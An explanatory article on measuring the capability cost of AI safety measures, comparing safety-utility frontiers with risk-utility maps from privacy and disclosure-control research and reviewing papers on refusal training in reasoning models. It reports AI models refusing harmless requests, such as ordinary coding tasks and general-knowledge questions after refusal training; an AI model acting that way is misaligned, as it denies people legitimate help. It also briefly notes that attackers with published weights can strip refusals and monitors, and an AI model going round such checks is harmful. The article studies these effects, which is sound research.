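# Measuring what AI safety measures cost: safety-utility frontiers and the methods of privacy research

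## What does it mean to say that a safety measure costs capability?

A safety intervention is any change a developer makes to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce harm. Examples include training a language model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its answers with filters, and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. These changes can also make the model do worse on reasoning tests, refuse harmless questions, or need more computing for the same work. Researchers call these side effects the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax, and usually report them as a single number. Statisticians have faced a similar problem since the 1960s, because altering data to protect the people in them also makes the data less useful. Privacy research has since produced methods for charting, estimating and bounding this loss of usefulness.

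### Operating points and frontiers

Suppose a developer has four versions of the same model and scores each from 0 to 100 on a safety test and on a capability test. Capability here means how well the model performs tasks when it attempts them.

| Version | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A (baseline, no intervention) | 60 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 76 |
| C | 95 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 70 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of scores that one method gives at one setting. One point dominates another when it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Version B beats D on both tests, so B dominates D, and somebody who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose D. Nothing in the table dominates A, B or C, so they make up the Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other available point dominates.

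Going from B to C gains ten points of safety and loses eleven of capability. This is a move along the frontier without any improvement in technique, and whether it is worth making depends on what the developer wants. Suppose a new training method yields a version E that scores 95 on safety and 76 on capability. E dominates both B and C, so the new method is an improvement in technique that shifts the frontier outward.

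The alignment tax is usually calculated by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the original model's score on a general test suite minus the model's score after safety training. For the invented versions, this gives a tax of 4 for B, 10 for D and 15 for C. D therefore looks better than C, although D is the one version that nobody should choose, because the tax leaves out how much safety improved. Reporting the safety gain beside the tax helps, but the two numbers still describe only one setting of the method. They don't show how much capability the model would lose at a stricter or looser setting.

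Published scores show the same problem. *SafeRI* (2026) compares several defences on a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, which handles images and text. The method it proposes, also called SafeRI, intervenes only where a gate detects risk. The tax and the verdict on dominance in the table below follow from the two reported scores.

| Method | Safety | General ability | Tax | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
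| Unmodified model | 86.56 | 67.85 | – | no |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | 0.21 | no |
| DTR | 86.14 | 66.11 | 1.74 | yes |
| IMMUNE | 82.32 | 61.90 | 5.95 | yes |
| Always-on LoRA (the adapter runs all the time) | 89.41 | 60.44 | 7.41 | no |
| SafeProbing | 88.07 | 57.23 | 10.62 | yes |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 88.85 | 44.95 | 22.90 | yes |

DTR has the second-lowest tax of the six defences, but the unmodified model beats it on both scores. Always-on LoRA has a tax more than four times as high as DTR's, but it is on the frontier because nothing else in the table is as safe. The table shows each method at only one setting, so we can't tell whether a lighter run of DPO would have kept more general ability.

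*StepSafe* (2026) presents a monitor that decides at each step of an AI agent's work whether to let it continue, and reports results for two settings of the monitor. Increasing the reward for letting harmless steps proceed raised utility from 80.0 to 84.3, but it also raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.6% to 32.4%. StepGuard, the strongest open-source alternative, scored 78.5 on utility, with 32.7% of attacks succeeding. Both StepSafe settings therefore did better than StepGuard's one reported setting on both measures, which is better evidence of an outward shift in the safety-utility frontier than a result from a single StepSafe setting would have been. Testing StepGuard at several settings would make the evidence stronger.

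Other experiments only move models along a line between safety and helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents under many configurations and found that gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77, meaning that a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variation). Optimising for both goals at once gave another point on that line. However, the training data included examples from models that scored highly on both, for instance by gathering information with their tools and then offering the user clear options without acting. Better behaviour was therefore evidently possible than these training runs achieved. By contrast, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which adds safety material before the usual post-training, reports both fewer successful attacks and higher utility at three model sizes.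 That is an outward shift, although the two axes don't measure the extra data and computing that the added stage needs.

A single method can also have settings that are not worth using. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in the training data of two 7-billion-parameter models. Raising the share made the models safer and gradually less useful. At very high shares, immediate safety barely improved while utility kept falling, so those settings are close to dominated on these two measures. But extra safety examples also helped the safe behaviour survive later training, and this benefit grew faster than immediate safety. If the safety axis measured that persistence instead, some of those settings might stay on the frontier.

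### Where the term comes from

The idea predates attempts to measure it. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. The EA Forum entry on the subject cites a 2017 text by Yudkowsky about added development time and a 2020 talk by Christiano. The worry in these early discussions was that less careful developers would overtake careful ones if safe systems were weaker or slower to build. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) accordingly asked how a safe system would compare with its rivals in performance, cost and date of arrival.

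Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic reported an early measurement on language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They ran the same tests with and without a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every model size. The format of the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did, which suggests that a small drop on one benchmark should be interpreted cautiously. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might well reduce performance.

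Their prompt also had a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. It took up part of the limited text that a model can process at once, and the model had to process it again for every use. The team then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. This saved space and computation but slightly reduced quality, as human raters preferred the model with the actual prompt about 53% of the time.

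Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided these costs into three kinds in his 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss on some task compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes include researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess was that for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, these came to 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three months when Leike wrote. He was concerned with how these taxes affect adoption, and thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a tenfold or hundredfold cost could be acceptable for AI systems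 that do alignment research, because they have no competitors.

Most later work has kept to the performance tax. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety tax of at most four percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks. Young complains in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) that researchers use "alignment tax" informally for any lost capability and measure it as the difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment.

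### Capability, usefulness, fidelity and computation

Even the performance tax combines several losses, and an intervention can cause one without the others. A filter that blocks every question about chemistry leaves the underlying model's capability in chemistry intact. But it removes the model's utility, meaning usefulness to legitimate users on some stated measure, for a chemistry teacher. Leike counted refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, and noted that standard benchmarks capture usability poorly. Some studies therefore chart over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as a separate loss. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, plots it against compliance with harmful requests. One model, Solar Open, complied with few harmful requests but refused about 19% of the harmless ones, and no model had both harmful compliance under 15%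 and over-refusal under 2%.

Fidelity is the closeness of an altered output, model or dataset to the original, and distortion is the numerical measure of the gap. Neither fidelity nor usefulness guarantees the other. A safer answer may share few words with the original and serve the reader just as well, while changing one digit in a medicine dose leaves the text almost identical but makes it dangerous. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* measures utility with ROUGE-L, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. This score reflects usefulness only to the extent that good answers resemble the reference. *SafeRI* instead averages results from tests of general ability, and *StepSafe* measures how well harmless work gets through. Two papers that each report a loss of five points of utility may therefore have measured different things.

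Extra computation can be traded against the other losses. As Sun and colleagues point out, guards that check a model's output add delay to every answer, and mixing general data back into safety training to preserve ability makes the training more expensive. Leike proposed to express the performance tax itself in this currency, by asking how much more computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to recover its old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (The essay also gives 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By the same rule the figure is 30%, unless the four answers come on top of a first attempt.)

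### The same problem in official statistics

A statistics office has to publish figures that researchers and governments can use without exposing the people who filled in the forms. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, call this a dual mandate and draw it as a frontier, with privacy loss on one axis and accuracy on the other. Even summary tables can reveal individual records. From the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau published more than 7.7 billion statistics about 309 million people, roughly 25 for each person. Each independent statistic is an equation, and with enough equations an outsider can solve for the individual records. The developer of a language model faces a comparable problem, because the model's answers have to help the many people with legitimate purposes, and some of the same information would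 help the few who intend harm. One difference is that the office knows the exact figure it is protecting, while most questions to a language model have many good answers.

Privacy research has a precise measure for the protective side of the chart. Differential privacy, which according to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have already deployed, limits how much one person's data can affect what an outsider sees. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published output, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. In the definition of Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

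Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) bounds the privacy loss. When ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless, much like a model that refuses every request. Larger values allow the output to reveal more about the data.

Randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, illustrates the inequality. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. The respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second flip decide the answer. Every respondent can therefore deny that the recorded answer was the true one. The recorded answer is true with probability 0.75, so somebody whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 0.75, and somebody whose true answer is no says yes with probability 0.25. The ratio of these two probabilities is 3, and the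 same holds for the answer no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The office can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes, because it knows how the coins behave: the expected share of recorded yeses is one quarter plus half the true share. But the estimate is noisier. Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016), in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, give the variance for any probability p of a true answer. For 1,000 respondents, of whom 10% would truthfully say yes, their formula gives these standard errors:

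| Probability of a true answer | ε | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 7.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.5 |
| 1 (direct question) | no limit | 0.9 |

At p = 0.75, the office would need more than nine times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question. Each row is an operating point of the same method. Plotting the rows gives a simple example of what statisticians call an R-U map, a chart of disclosure risk against data utility.

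A different method can be much more accurate at the same ε. The office collects the true answers, counts the yeses and adds a single random number to the total. Dwork and colleagues show that this reduces the error from the privacy protection by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of respondents. Abowd and Schmutte define accuracy as fidelity to the value the office would have published without protection, measured by the expected squared gap between the two. For 1,000 people and ε = ln 3, the typical gap is about 27 people with randomised response and about 1.3 with the noisy total. On a chart of ε against accuracy, this is a large outward shift. The chart does not show that the office now holds everybody's true answer and that respondents have to trust it to keep those answers safe, whereas randomised response protected them even from the interviewer.

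## How do privacy researchers chart disclosure risk against usefulness?

Randomised response and the noisy total each protect a single count. Many users of official statistics want the individual records instead, with every respondent's income, age and household size. Deleting the names does not make these records safe. An outsider can buy a marketing database that includes names, match someone's age, occupation and region to a survey record, and read off the income. Statistics offices therefore also alter the records by rounding values, capping the highest ones, swapping values between people or adding random noise.

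Each of these methods has a setting, such as the amount of noise, and around 2000 offices still chose that setting largely by rules of thumb. Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, proposed choosing it from a chart called the R-U confidentiality map. The office picks a protection method, a measure of disclosure risk, R, such as the share of records an outsider could link to the right name, and a measure of utility, U, for some legitimate use of the data. It applies the method at a series of settings, calculates R and U for each, and plots the pairs, which usually form a curve. A horizontal line marks the highest risk the office will tolerate, and the best setting is the one with the most utility on or below that line. The office can plot a second method as another curve on the same chart.

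The map does not determine where the office should put the line. *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2011) argues that risk-utility formulations are a powerful guide to thinking about disclosure but not a sound enough basis for action.

### Adding noise to a column of incomes

In the simplest case, a file holds one number for each of n people, drawn from a population with mean μ and variance σ². The office adds an independent random error with mean zero and variance λ² to each number and publishes the results.

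A legitimate user wants to know the population mean and takes the average of the published values. Each value has variance σ² + λ², so the average has an expected squared error of (σ² + λ²)/n. Duncan and colleagues define utility as the reciprocal of this error:

U = n / (σ² + λ²).

The outsider wants one person's number. If the outsider can link that person to a record, the obvious guess is the published value, which is wrong by exactly the noise. The expected squared error is λ², and the risk is again the reciprocal:

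R = 1 / λ².

Noise hurts the outsider far more than the user, because most of it cancels out when the user averages over n people.

In the paper's example, n is 200, σ² is 1 and the highest tolerable risk is 5. Keeping 1/λ² at or below 5 requires a noise variance of at least 0.20. At 0.20, the utility is 200/1.2, or about 167, which is a sixth less than the unaltered file's 200, and the outsider's guess is typically wrong by 0.45 standard deviations. Duncan and colleagues give slightly different figures, with a variance of 0.21 and a utility of 165.

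An outsider who cannot link the record has to fall back on the published average. The squared error of that guess is the user's own error plus the squared distance between the target and the mean, which is σ² for a typical person. The risk is then

R = n / ((n + 1)σ² + λ²).

Without any noise this is 200/201, or about 1. That is well below the limit of 5, so the office can publish the file unaltered. Making linkage harder can therefore preserve much of the file's utility. The office can do this by publishing only a sample of the population, since a record that seems to match may then belong to somebody else.

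| Noise variance λ² | Utility | Risk if the outsider uses the linked record | Risk if the outsider uses the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no limit | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 182 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 167 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the linked record gives a worse estimate than the mean. A sensible outsider would use the mean instead, so the risk is 0.98, not 0.33. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 3 therefore halves the utility and adds almost no protection. Calculating the risk from a weak attack understates it. An outsider who knows the mean, the spread and the amount of noise can do better by taking a weighted average of the linked record and the mean. At a noise variance of 0.2, this raises the risk from 5 to about 6, which is over the limit.

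The conclusion that no noise is needed also depends on the target being typical. If the target's income is exactly the mean, the published average is an excellent guess, and R equals U at every setting. Whether this counts as disclosure is debatable, because the outsider would have made nearly the same guess if the person had never answered the survey. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) concludes that, for now, the counterfactual approach is best suited to comparing privacy with utility. This approach compares what an outsider can infer with and without a person's data, and it underlies differential privacy. By that standard, the average earner has lost very little privacy.

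### What the outsider knows

Duncan and colleagues distinguish between an outsider who knows only that the target belongs to the population, one who knows that the target is somewhere in the file, and one who knows which record is the target's. In their model, the first two carry the same risk when the outsider is after one particular person, because the best guess in both cases is the average.

The risk also depends on what the outsider knows. Suppose the outsider cannot link the record but knows that the target's income is at the 99th percentile, and so guesses the 99th percentile of the published values. With a noise variance of 0.2, the paper's formula gives a risk of about 7.5, so the setting that was barely safe against linkage is unsafe here. With a noise variance of 1, the risk is about 0.94, slightly less than with linkage, because heavy noise stretches the whole distribution and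 moves the published 99th percentile away from the true one. The two risk curves cross, so which outsider poses the greater risk depends on the amount of noise.

The same paper tested this on real data, the household incomes of part-time teachers at private schools in the United States. Incomes cannot be negative, so the researchers set any noisy value below zero to zero. This made the simple formulas inaccurate, so they simulated 200 noisy versions of the file at each noise level. They required the outsider's typical error to be at least $5,000. To protect the highest earner, they needed a noise variance equal to 12% of the variance of incomes, which kept 89% of the utility. No amount of noise was enough for the lowest earner. That person's income was $2,000, so an outsider who guessed the smallest published value could not underestimate it by more than $2,000.

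For every target the researchers examined, an outsider who knew the target's rank in the file could guess better than one who knew which record it was. They also used the map to compare two methods, and found that doubling the noise variance for incomes above $35,000 gave a target at the 99th percentile the required protection with less loss of utility than adding equal noise for everybody. They caution that an agency must prepare for several kinds of outsider and can't choose a method from one such map.

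Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar and Bras-Amorós (2020), in *General Confidentiality and Utility Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing*, assume the best-informed intruder possible, who already has the complete original data and wants only to match each altered record to its original. This intruder can learn nothing new about anybody and is trying only to discredit the office releasing the data. The assumption is unrealistic, but it means the office doesn't have to guess what outsiders know.

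### When more protection stops helping

When researchers have no formula for disclosure risk, they can measure it by experiment. The statisticians Jay Kim and William Winkler added noise to 64,998 records from a 1993 housing survey, in proportion to the spread and correlations of the data. They picked 771 records with unusual combinations of characteristics from the original file and used matching software to look for each one among the noisy records. Duncan and colleagues turned the results into an R-U map. R is the share of the 771 targets that the software linked correctly. U is 1/(1 + λ²), the precision of an average relative to the unaltered data, where λ² is now the variance of the noise as a multiple of each variable's own variance.

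As λ² rose from 0.0049 to 0.2333, the share of correct links fell from about 16% to 11%, and utility fell from nearly 1 to 0.81. At the last setting, λ² = 9, utility dropped to 0.10, but the software still linked between 10% and 11% of the targets. Duncan and colleagues conclude that raising λ² beyond about 0.2 has little value for these data. Most of the records that remained linkable had blank or capped values in their numerical fields, which the noise left unchanged. Protecting them takes a different method, and Winkler's solution was to swap values between similar records.

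The result also depends on the definition of risk. At every noise level, the software linked a little over 50 targets to the wrong record. An outsider who could not tell which links were wrong would have been correct about 70% of the time with the least noise and 60% with the most. On that measure, even the first part of the curve is fairly flat. Both measures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary release, because the targets were unusual and the software could match records against the original data.

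### The same noise for different users

Utility depends on the user's task, just as risk depends on the outsider's knowledge. In *Database Security and Confidentiality*, Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2004) compare users who want an average with users who want the slope of a regression line, which measures how much one variable changes with another. Suppose the noise variance is 15% of a variable's own variance. A user who estimates an average loses 13% of the utility. A user who estimates a slope loses nothing if both variables carry noise with the same correlation as the data. But if only the explanatory variable is noisy, the estimated slope is on average 13% too small. With 200 records and a moderate relationship (R² = 0.3), this user loses more than half the utility, according to the paper's formulas.

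Users can correct most of this error if the office tells them how much noise it added. In the same example, publishing that number roughly doubles the utility. The 2001 paper warns that the number can also help an outsider, so publishing it changes both disclosure risk and usefulness.

### Many measures at once

An office that cares about five risks and five uses would need 25 two-axis charts to see every pair. The 2004 paper suggested plotting a weighted average or the maximum of several values, and *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem* used multiple measures of both risk and utility. In *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) compare six ways of displaying multiple risk and utility measures together. They used eight programs to generate artificial records imitating those in an Austrian survey of incomes and living conditions, ran each program ten times, and scored the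 results on five risk measures and five utility measures. One risk measure is the chance of detecting that a person's record was used to build the generator. One utility measure counts households made up entirely of children, which should not exist.

Their simplest display is a heatmap, a coloured table with a row for each program and a column for each measure, so that a bad score on one measure stays visible. A biplot uses principal component analysis to compress all ten measures into two new axes that retain as much of the variation as possible (about 79% here), and it shows which measures rise and fall together. By most of the risk and utility measures in this survey, programs that reproduced the data better also disclosed more.

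The display closest to the original map averages all the risk scores into one number and all the utility scores into another. Four of the eight programs were on the frontier by this method. But averaging requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the frontier. Thees and colleagues demonstrate this with four invented programs:

| Program | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Average of raw scores | Average after rescaling to 0–1 | Average after standardising |
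|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 62.2 | 0.89 | 152.2 | dominated | dominated | dominated |
| 2 | 0.62 | 65.0 | 0.47 | 112.3 | dominated | frontier | frontier |
| 3 | 0.33 | 145.9 | 0.12 | 154.2 | frontier | frontier | frontier |
| 4 | 0.06 | 127.5 | 0.71 | 98.8 | frontier | frontier | dominated |

If we compare the programs on each of the four measures separately, none dominates another, and rescaling a measure doesn't change that. But with many measures, almost every program ends up on the frontier, which gives the office little help in choosing.

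An average risk score can also hide a serious weakness. Templ and Thees work through an example with three artificial datasets in *riskutility*, which describes their software for such assessments. One dataset is a near-copy of the original that changes only incomes, by about 3%. Another consists of independent random draws, which preserve none of the relationships between variables. The near-copy has a lower average risk (0.33 against 0.67) and higher utility, so it dominates the independent draws on the chart. Yet Templ and Thees reject the near-copy as too close to the original data and recommend the independent draws for public release. The scores are what one would expect if the near-copy was the worst of the three on one risk measure and the best on the other two.

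Averaging is easier to defend for utility than for risk, because different users have different tasks. An outsider can choose whichever attack works best, which is a reason to plot the maximum risk rather than the average. The confidentiality scores of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues are similarly strict, because they fall to zero if even one variable keeps its original ranking.

### From survey files to safety interventions

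The parts of the map have rough counterparts in a language model:

| Part of the map | Noisy survey file | Safety intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | the unaltered file | the baseline model |
| Setting | noise variance | filter threshold, steering strength or number of training epochs (passes through the safety data) |
| Adversary's knowledge | which record is the target's | which requests get past the protection, and how it works |
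| Risk | accuracy of the outsider's guess | for example, the share of attacks that succeed |
| User's task | estimating an average or a slope | for example, writing code or asking about chemistry |

The adjustable setting is the part of the privacy method that transfers best to AI safety. A typical filter gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. A developer can score a fixed set of test requests once and then calculate the result for any threshold, which gives a whole curve with little extra computation. Each new steering strength requires running the model again on every test. With safety training, the developer can save a copy of the model after each epoch and test the copies, but a second training run may produce a different curve. Combining a filter with steering gives a grid of settings, and automated search can help decide which to try. The two settings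 reported for the StepSafe monitor give two points on such a curve.

More noise always lowers both the utility and the accuracy of the linked record, by amounts that the office can calculate in advance. By contrast, a higher steering strength is not guaranteed to make a model steadily safer, so the developer has to measure each point. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call the usual practice of statistics offices "utility-first". The office alters the data in a way that keeps them useful, measures the remaining risk, and tries again if it is too high. A "privacy-first" office starts from a guaranteed limit, such as a value of ε, and accepts the utility that results. A developer who trains a model to refuse and then tests it with known attacks is working utility-first. Unlike ε, a filter threshold puts no upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

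The user's task corresponds less closely to its counterpart in privacy research. In the survey example, noise reduces usefulness little because the user wants an average over 200 people, while the outsider wants one person's value. Language model users and attackers both usually want one good answer, so making every answer slightly less accurate would hurt both about equally. A safety intervention must instead distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the loss of usefulness then falls mostly on people whose harmless requests look dangerous. Averaging over all users can make that loss look small.

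The two cases differ most in their adversaries. Duncan and colleagues' outsider has legitimate access to the published file, just as many attackers of a language model are ordinary users of it. But the outsider's three states of knowledge concern the target, whereas a model's attacker needs to know about the defence, and perhaps enough about the subject to use the answer. The outsider can analyse the file for as long as they like but cannot ask the office for another version. A model's user can rephrase a refused request many times, so the risk at a given setting also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The developer of a hosted model can respond by changing the filter, while an office cannot recall a published file. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the attacker can bypass an external filter, switch off the steering or retrain the model to undo its refusals. The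 outsider cannot remove the office's protection in the same way, because the file does not list the random numbers that the office added. A risk score for a model with published weights therefore needs to include attacks that modify the model.

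## How much ability does safety training remove?

Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to two thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests. Much of this variation comes from the training method and the wording of the refusals, so models that end up about equally safe can lose very different amounts of ability.

### The first measurements

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored lower on some standard language benchmarks after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the same effect in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In their main version of RLHF, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the first model trained on the best ones. As the scores rose over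 repeated rounds, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Answers to common-sense questions improved at first and then declined, so the effect on that test depended on when training stopped.

Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the weights. They ran the methods at a range of settings and plotted the results as frontiers. The simplest method beat nearly all the others. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before RLHF and θ for the weights afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

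(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

Changing α takes no further training, so a single training run gives a whole frontier. The paper recommends α = 0.2, which in its tests reduced the loss of ability without hurting alignment. Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than mixing old pretraining text into the new training, even with four times as much old text as new data. However, the alignment score combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so these frontiers don't isolate how much ability is lost to safety training.

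### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how refusal training affects reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. Its main subject was s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked examples of reasoning. The reasoning training had raised the model's average on three reasoning tests from 40.76% to 63.40%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

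Huang and colleagues trained all the model's weights for five epochs on each of two datasets, in separate runs. Each dataset paired 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, each refusal follows lengthy reasoning about the request. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors.

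The short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8% and average reasoning accuracy to 32.49%. The reasoned refusals cut harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.31%. Neither dataset is better on both measures, and because each was tested at only one setting, we can't tell which would reduce accuracy less at the same level of safety.

### How much of the loss could be chance?

Of the three tests, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and AIME24 consists of the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition. A score of 40% on AIME24 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores is even more uncertain. The table gives each drop with its standard error, calculated from the number of questions.

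| Test | Questions | Before safety training | After short refusals | Drop | After reasoned refusals | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 ± 10.9 | 30.0 | 10.0 ± 12.2 |
| GPQA | 198 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 23.2 ± 4.9 | 51.5 | 7.1 ± 5.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 ± 2.6 | 87.4 | 4.2 ± 1.9 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 32.5 | 30.9 ± 4.1 | 56.3 | 7.1 ± 4.5 |

As a rule of thumb, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once a drop exceeds two standard errors. All the drops after short refusals pass this test. After reasoned refusals, only the drop on MATH500 passes, and only just. (These errors treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question would probably give smaller ones.)

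The average drop of 7.1 points is uncertain mainly because the 30 AIME questions count for as much as the 500 in MATH500. The model answered 586 of the 728 questions correctly before the training with reasoned refusals and 548 afterwards. If every question counts equally, the drop is 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The training with reasoned refusals therefore probably reduced the model's ability somewhat, but the true drop could be anywhere from one to nine points.

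Huang and colleagues also tested two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on GPQA. Training on short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points, or three standard errors. With reasoned refusals, DeepSeek32B's score fell by one point, which is two questions out of 198. LIMO32B's fell by eight points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On these scores, the original LIMO32B dominates this safety-trained version because it is better on both measures.

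Standard errors based on the number of questions don't account for differences in training runs or scoring. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained s1.1-32B on the short refusals, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Their model's GPQA score after training was almost identical, at 35.4%. But its MATH500 score fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18 points, compared with the 43 points Huang and colleagues found. The two MATH500 scores after training are more than eight standard errors apart, so the difference must come from the training runs or the scoring. Xie and colleagues cut off answers at 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which may also explain why their untrained model scored only 26.7% on AIME24 instead of 40%. However, that gap is only four questions and could be chance.

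### Is it safety that costs the ability?

Training on the short refusals teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but also to stop reasoning after one sentence. Long reasoning had made s1.1-32B good at mathematics, so a model that learned to reason briefly would do worse on these tests even if it learned nothing about safety. After this training, the model's average score was eight points lower than that of the chat model it was built from.

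To separate the two effects, researchers could train another copy of the model on 1,000 harmless questions, each with the same kind of fixed one-sentence thought and a brief answer. If this copy lost as much ability, brevity would explain the loss. The reasoned refusals also need a control, which would use harmless questions with reasoning from the same source as SafeChain's. Huang and colleagues ran neither control. They compared the trained models with the untouched one, so their safety tax includes any ability the model would have lost from further training of this kind, even on harmless questions.

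A low score can also mean that the model declined to try. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that models often refused ordinary coding tasks after refusal training that could change all their weights. A widely used coding test starts each answer for the model with a sentence announcing a Python solution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this opening explains the high coding scores that the SafeChain paper reported for such a model. If they are right, the model could still program when the test started its answer.

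Multiple-choice tests give similar evidence. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of several chat models on about 4,000 attack prompts paired with safe responses. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the score of LLaMA3.1-8B fell from 54.5% to 9.3% and that of Mistral-7B from 56.8% to 6.3%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Scores this far below chance must come from refusals or answers in the wrong format, and when Mou and colleagues read the outputs, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. The drop is a serious loss of utility, but the scores don't show that the models lost the knowledge.

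An experiment by Xie and colleagues comes closest to the missing control. They suspected that refusals written by people or other models damage reasoning because the wording is unfamiliar to the model being trained. They had the model restate each thought and refusal in its own words, discarded the failed attempts, and trained it on the rest. Training on the original short refusals lowered the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 from 57.8% to 18.5% on four reasoning tests, while training on the reworded ones lowered it only to 48.7%. Average safety rose from 38.3% before training to 99.5% with the original refusals and 96.3% with the reworded ones.

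About three quarters of the loss therefore came from the form of the examples. The rewording may also have made the thoughts longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of short thoughts. The remaining loss of nine points could come from learning to refuse or from further training in general.

The amount of data matters too. Ten of the original short refusals were enough to raise average safety from 38.3% to 89.3%. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues increased the number of refusals from 100 to several hundred. Training on far fewer examples may therefore give a much better tradeoff, provided that reasoning accuracy stays high with so few.

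### Smaller changes to the weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning, the method that Huang and colleagues used, can change every entry in such a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + c · BA.

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and c is a fixed scaling factor. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains 10,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 25 million. A rank-1 correction responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and changes the output along a single direction.

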